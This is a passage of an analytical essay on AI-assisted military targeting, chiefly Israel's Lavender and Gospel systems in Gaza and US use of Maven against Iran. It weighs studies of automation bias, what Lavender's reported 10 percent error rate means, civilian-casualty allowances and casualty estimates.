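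The study most relevant to Gaza is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

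This study is the best evidence against Schwarz's claim about trust, because it comes from the army in question. But it measures willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a wrong target, and a convincing explanation could also lead someone to approve a wrong target. After Schneier (2026) publicised the study in *AI for Military Support*, one reader wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching.

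None of these experiments included a standing order to accept the list, a superior shouting for more targets, or hundreds of approvals in a row. Repetition may matter a lot. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has heard that a list is 90 percent right, and who never learns which names were wrong, has little reason to stay alert. The Israeli personnel may have been cautious in the way people are on their first day with a system, and Schwarz could still be right about how people behave on their hundredth day.

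Officers in the field have also overruled their tools. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Israeli officers noticed that a system had misread a school exam list as a list of militants, and that they also caught a false translation. These cases count against any claim that reviewers always defer, though they don't show how many errors reviewers missed. Someone had to look at the document itself or compare the translation with the original to catch these mistakes, and checking only that a target was male would have missed both.

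### Whether a human decision is enough

The Israeli and US militaries both say that people remain in charge. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, a basic principle of the Israeli military is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. The article also lists automation bias among the technical challenges. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The 20-second checks that officers described were human decisions, so a rule requiring only a human decision would not have prevented them.

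Diplomats have concentrated instead on autonomous weapons, which the United Nations had been discussing for more than ten years, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* noted in 2024. Lavender falls outside those talks because a person approves its targets, so a state could accept a complete ban on autonomous weapons and still use a 20-second human check to approve targets.

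The UN expert group's provisional text of May 2025 asks states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, but in the context of autonomous weapons. A separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, also covers decision-support systems and asks states to train their users against the bias. Training might help a reviewer who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one ordered to check only a single fact. In 2026 EGIC's *A remodelled war at scale* still judged that states were unlikely to finalise a global framework.

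Final approval also comes late in the process. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that AI can determine which options reach a commander before he weighs them. He may think hard about the building highlighted on his screen and never learn about the alternatives.

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. Maven, which Palantir now supplies, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Noah Sylvia said in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Experts quoted in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* feared that human oversight was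 becoming a rubber stamp. Israel reportedly also relied on such systems against Iran, but most published detail concerns the American side.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that one of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Later reports blamed outdated intelligence and a poorly maintained no-strike list, the record of places that forces must not attack. No public account establishes how long anyone spent reviewing the target, or whether a reviewer trusted Maven over contrary evidence. Still, a person with time and a recent image could have noticed a school, so Minab illustrates Schwarz's point about deliberation better than it illustrates automation bias.

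Shereshevsky thinks the deeper danger is that targeting software could lead even careful, sceptical officers who don't defer to it to destroy much more. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, sometimes only because they couldn't find or strike everything. Software that supplies far more lawful targets removes that practical limit. He accepts that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would show more restraint without such tools.

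Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University have proposed stricter proportionality rules for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal once expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would apply however much the reviewer trusted the software. But states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and Shereshevsky warns that the defending side might respond by moving more fighters among civilians.

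## Whether more accurate targeting meant fewer civilian deaths

The Israeli military told the Washington Post, in a statement reprinted by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made its targeting more accurate. Lucy Suchman and Elke Schwarz both doubt this. Even if the tools made each strike more accurate, they could still add to the death toll if they also led to many more strikes.

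### The case for the tools

The IDF's argument starts with the amount of intelligence it collects. Satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents may all bear on one house, and an analyst who overlooks one of them may misjudge the house. The IDF says its tools direct analysts to the most recent and relevant material, and that this reduces their errors and the unintended harm to civilians.

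Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at the US Military Academy, turns this into a legal argument in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Attackers must take feasible precautions, including checking that a target isn't civilian. Schmitt argues that software combining what an army knows about a target makes this check more thorough and gives analysts more time for it. It may also protect bystanders, since a planner who knows which part of a building Hamas uses may be able to damage only that part. He thinks an army would arguably break the law in some cases by not using such tools.

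He describes how the tools should work and has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses them. He also accepts the claim that Lavender makes no predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture. He thinks critics of the 20-second check overlook the steps that follow it, but B. says the next step was to examine collateral damage, which can't reveal whether the target himself is a civilian.

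Another defence of AI targeting is that people under stress choose targets badly. B. told Abraham that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost someone on 7 October. He also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Using software keeps revenge out of the choice of targets, but its lack of emotion may also make it easier for people to approve a great many of them.

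Tal Mimran and three co-authors also warn, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), against "glorifying human attributes" to condemn machines. They qualify their defence, conceding that automation bias is hard to avoid in heavy fighting and saying that states should review the legality of such tools before using them. Mimran later told the Washington Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but that he didn't think it had transformed its quality.

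The most direct evidence for the military's side comes from a 2026 study by the sociologist Ori Schwarz in *Big Data & Society*. It draws on interviews that Schwarz and the historian Adam Raz each conducted with Israeli reserve officers who knew the targeting systems. One officer said he had run a live experiment comparing an AI with a group of intelligence officers, and that in most cases the AI was more often correct. If he had bombed according to the officers' judgement, he said, "I would bomb more innocent people."

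Comparing the tool with human analysts is right, because the military would otherwise rely on analysts, who also make mistakes. But the published account gives no error rates and doesn't identify the tool or the conditions of the test. An internal audit, however, found that one language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer, according to two people who spoke to the Washington Post. Both findings could be right, since the military uses many programs for different tasks.

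Another of Ori Schwarz's interviewees, an officer, said that the Gospel enforces the rule that every target needs two independent sources, and that nobody can get around it. That is a real advantage over a tired analyst under pressure from a commander, but software that holds junior staff to a rule can't stop their superiors from changing it. The same officer said that users could lower the score at which a suggestion was worth investigating. Two people told the Washington Post that, for Lavender, the army cut the required pieces of human-derived intelligence from two to one at the start of the war.

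### What the 10 percent error rate measures

The 90 percent accuracy figure for Lavender came from a random sample of several hundred names already on its list, so the 10 percent error rate is a share of the people on the list. On a list of 37,000, it means 3,700 people wrongly listed and 33,300 correctly listed. Gaza had about 2.27 million residents besides those 33,300, so the software would have wrongly listed 0.16 percent of them, or about one in 600.

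Both percentages describe the same performance. Militants are such a small part of the population that software can leave more than 99.8 percent of non-militants off the list and still be wrong about one in ten of the people on it. The one-in-ten error rate is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to bomb a listed man's house.

Even that figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people on a list of 37,000. Nobody has reported a sample from when the list was at its longest.

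Abraham also leaves unclear what counted as correct. He first describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but then treats the 10 percent as people who didn't belong to its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing, so the error rate for the military wing may be higher than 10 percent.

Facial recognition has a similar limit. A soldier told the Washington Post that the military obtained photographs of people in their homes and compared them with images of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active members. A contributor to the Lieber Institute adds that poor lighting, movement and awkward camera angles, all common in Gaza, make false matches more likely.

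Other mistakes occur after the list is made, and correct names on it don't prevent them. On several occasions, according to Abraham's sources, the military bombed a home when the target wasn't there, because officers hadn't checked in real time.

The reports also do not say that Israel attacked everyone on the list. B. spoke of "thousands". Another source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the sources say the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, and one said that tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems some weeks later. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior suspects came before the army trusted the list without further checks. The figure of 3,700 estimates how many people were wrongly exposed to attack, and nobody can work out a number of deaths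 from it.

### Why better accuracy can go with more deaths

A strike on a person at home can kill civilians in two ways. It can kill bystanders, and the target himself may turn out to be a civilian. If each strike is aimed at one person and kills him, then:

expected civilian deaths = strikes × (bystanders killed per strike + share of targets misidentified)

The numbers below are invented.

| Campaign | Strikes | Bystanders killed per strike | Targets misidentified | Expected civilian deaths |
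|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, less accurate | 1,000 | 2 | 20% | 2,200 |
| Slow, more accurate | 1,000 | 2 | 10% | 2,100 |
| Fast, more accurate | 10,000 | 2 | 10% | 21,000 |
| Fast, more accurate, fewer bystanders | 10,000 | 1 | 10% | 11,000 |

Halving the error rate saves 100 lives in the slow campaign, but carrying out about 5 percent more strikes, 1,048 instead of 1,000, would cancel that gain. Accuracy matters even less when there are more bystanders per strike. With 15 bystanders per strike, increasing the number of strikes by less than 1 percent would cancel the gain.

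Schmitt's point about knowing which part of a building to hit is more promising than his point about identification, because reducing the number of bystanders does far more good. But he notes that neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates collateral damage.

A defender of the tools could reply that the fast campaign also kills 9,000 militants instead of 800 and may end the war sooner. Blaise Misztal told the Washington Post that the faster Israel destroys its enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. But the war in Gaza was still going on in May 2025, after 19 months. By then, an Israeli intelligence database had recorded the deaths of about 8,900 of the 47,653 militants it named, and American intelligence estimates suggested that Hamas had recruited 15,000 more. The war might have lasted even longer without the tools, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

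### How many bystanders the army would accept

Commanders set the civilian-casualty allowance, which limits how many bystanders a strike may be expected to kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. On several occasions, it authorised more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. One source said that the army authorised about 300 for Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander whom Israel killed in the Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023, and that it had only an imprecise fix on his location.

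These limits were much higher than earlier ones. Mimran said that in 2014 the Israeli military accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. Peter Gersten, an American general in the war against Islamic State, said he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

The allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per named target was a maximum, and most strikes killed far fewer people, so multiplying it by the 37,000 names would produce a meaningless total. Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first five weeks, and Gaza's health ministry counted some 15,000 deaths in the first six. That is roughly one death per target, although the average includes tunnels and empty buildings as well as crowded homes, and leaves out uncounted bodies under the rubble.

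The allowance for civilian deaths nevertheless affected how many homes the army could bomb. B. said that after about a week it fell from 15 to five, which "made it really difficult for us to attack" because whole families were at home. Then it rose again. The software had already supplied the names, so while the allowance was five, it restrained the bombing more than any shortage of targets did.

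The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category, and a numerical limit can be consistent with that denial. An army can use such a limit to decide which strikes need a more senior officer's approval, while a commander still weighs each strike below it. A., who served in a targeting room, said that this weighing did not happen and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". If he is right, the legal fault is that the number replaced the commander's judgement.

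Any allowance for civilian deaths also depends on a reliable estimate of who is inside. The soldier who spoke to the Washington Post described how his unit made this estimate for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, took that as the number of people present and divided it by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, a program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

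If 10,000 people normally live in a district and 2,500 phones are active, the program shows green. But if each phone belongs to an adult with one child, 5,000 people are still there, half the usual population. The formula also missed anyone whose phone had run out of power after Israel cut Gaza's electricity supply.

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found related data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a census from ten years earlier. The organisation could not confirm how the military used the data. The military says it combines several methods to make its estimates as accurate as circumstances allow.

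### A separate reason for every strike

Ori Schwarz argues that the bombing could have killed as many people even if the software had made no mistakes. His study focuses on the air campaign of 8 to 27 October 2023. In his view, the military wanted to kill and destroy on a very large scale but had not abandoned the law of war. Lawyers helped approve air strikes, and pilots expected a lawful target for every bomb. The army therefore needed a separate justification for each person and building, and AI helped its analysts find thousands of these justifications quickly. The strikes, each with its own justification, together flattened neighbourhoods.

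One officer gave him the example of a missile hidden under a residential complex. Destroying the complex would kill hundreds of civilians, but the officer said the missile "gives me the moral cover". On this account, the intelligence is correct, and better accuracy would strengthen the justification without saving anyone in the building.

His interviewees' accounts also cast doubt on the picture of officers approving whatever the software produced. Analysts wanted an explanation they could defend, and one recalled the question of how he would explain a target "tomorrow in The Hague". Analysts distrusted a score on its own, so developers showed them that a respected colleague, called Sharon in the study, had already checked the target. This is hard to reconcile with 20-second approvals, unless the interviewees were describing other systems or calmer weeks.

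The argument depends on whether the army would have bombed less if it had lacked a justification for each target. Some evidence suggests it would have. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, reportedly complained that the military had struck only 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said he didn't have 5,000 targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care." So a shortage of approved targets could limit the bombing even when the prime minister wanted more.

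But Ori Schwarz admits that nobody knows whether pilots would have refused to bomb without such targets. The military had also relaxed other rules within days, including those on warnings and civilian deaths. If its software had been slower, it might have relaxed its definition of a target further.

His thesis also exposes a limit of the law, because proportionality applies to single strikes and does not cap the total civilian deaths from many lawful ones. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* points out that the legal limits are the same whatever technology an army uses, but that speed and scale strain the procedures for applying them.

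When an army misidentifies a target, the legal question is how hard its officers tried to verify him. The law allows for honest mistakes, so an error rate of 10 percent is not automatically a violation. But if an army knows that one name in ten is wrong and could check further, yet checks only that the target is male, it has a weak claim to have taken every feasible precaution. An officer who defended the practice told Abraham that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". Lack of time might excuse a short check on a man firing a rocket, but it is a poor excuse when the army has chosen to attack a suspect while he is asleep at home.

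One of Ori Schwarz's interviewees said that the military rejected a proposal to send the highest-scoring targets straight to aircraft, and that even 99.1 percent accuracy would not have been enough to let a machine decide alone. Yet by Abraham's account, 90 percent was enough to reduce the human check to a few seconds. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that protection for civilians could decline in this way, as states replace legal assessment with probabilities.

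### What the casualty figures can show

The most detailed estimate of the civilian share of deaths comes from +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian published in 2025. The estimate uses a database of 47,653 militants from Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, which as of May 2025 listed 7,330 as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. By then Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Subtracting the 8,900 named militants from that total leaves a civilian share of 83 percent, and subtracting only those listed as certainly dead raises it to 86 percent.

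The calculation counts everyone not named in the database as a civilian, including fighters whom Israel killed but couldn't identify and men who fought without belonging to either group. The words "at least" in the headline are therefore too strong. But studies suggest that the ministry missed many deaths, and if most of those people were civilians, the true share could be higher.

The military confirmed that the database existed and at first did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why. Its own public totals had gone up and down. In August 2024 it said 17,000 militants had been killed, and two months later it said 14,000. In June 2025 an Israeli research centre, citing military sources, put the total at 23,000. Even if 23,000 of the 53,000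 people killed were militants, about 57 percent of the dead would be civilians.

Women and children made up 64 percent of the dead in the October 2023 air campaign that Ori Schwarz studied. For the offensive that began in March 2025, The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, that put the civilian share at about 94 percent. Lavender's early use alone can't explain that share, because the reported mass targeting of junior militants had ended long before. Israeli troops also shot civilians who were trying to get food that summer, and those deaths did not result from a target list.

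Percentages like these are also a poor test of what faster targeting did, because a military could truthfully report a lower percentage of civilian deaths while killing many more civilians. In the invented example above, civilians make up 73 percent of the dead in the slow, less accurate campaign and 70 percent in the fast, more accurate one, but the fast campaign kills almost ten times as many civilians.

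Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, who had once worked on opposite sides of Israeli-Palestinian negotiations, argued in January 2024 that the number of civilian deaths strongly suggested that Israel had not calibrated its tools to minimise harm (*Algorithms of War*, Lieber Institute). This is reasonable as a first suspicion, and they are right to ask for more transparency, but the toll also reflects how many civilian deaths commanders allowed and Hamas's use of civilian areas. The legal scholar Mais Qandeel has since studied the technologies, and her university announced the study under the title *AI and surveillance contribute to attacks on civilians* (Örebro University, 2026). A tool can contribute to such attacks without raising the total number of deaths, if the army would otherwise have carried out similar attacks by other means.

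The military and its critics are comparing the war with different alternatives. The military says that its tools minimised harm, which is true if analysts working by hand would have chosen as many targets and made more mistakes. Critics say that the tools led to more deaths, which is true if those analysts would have found far fewer targets and the army would have bombed less. The target-production figures support the critics, since a small increase in strikes is enough to outweigh a large improvement in identification. But the army could also have filled its list by hand by adding more tower blocks and loosening its definitions, and nobody knows how many strikes it would have carried out without the tools.
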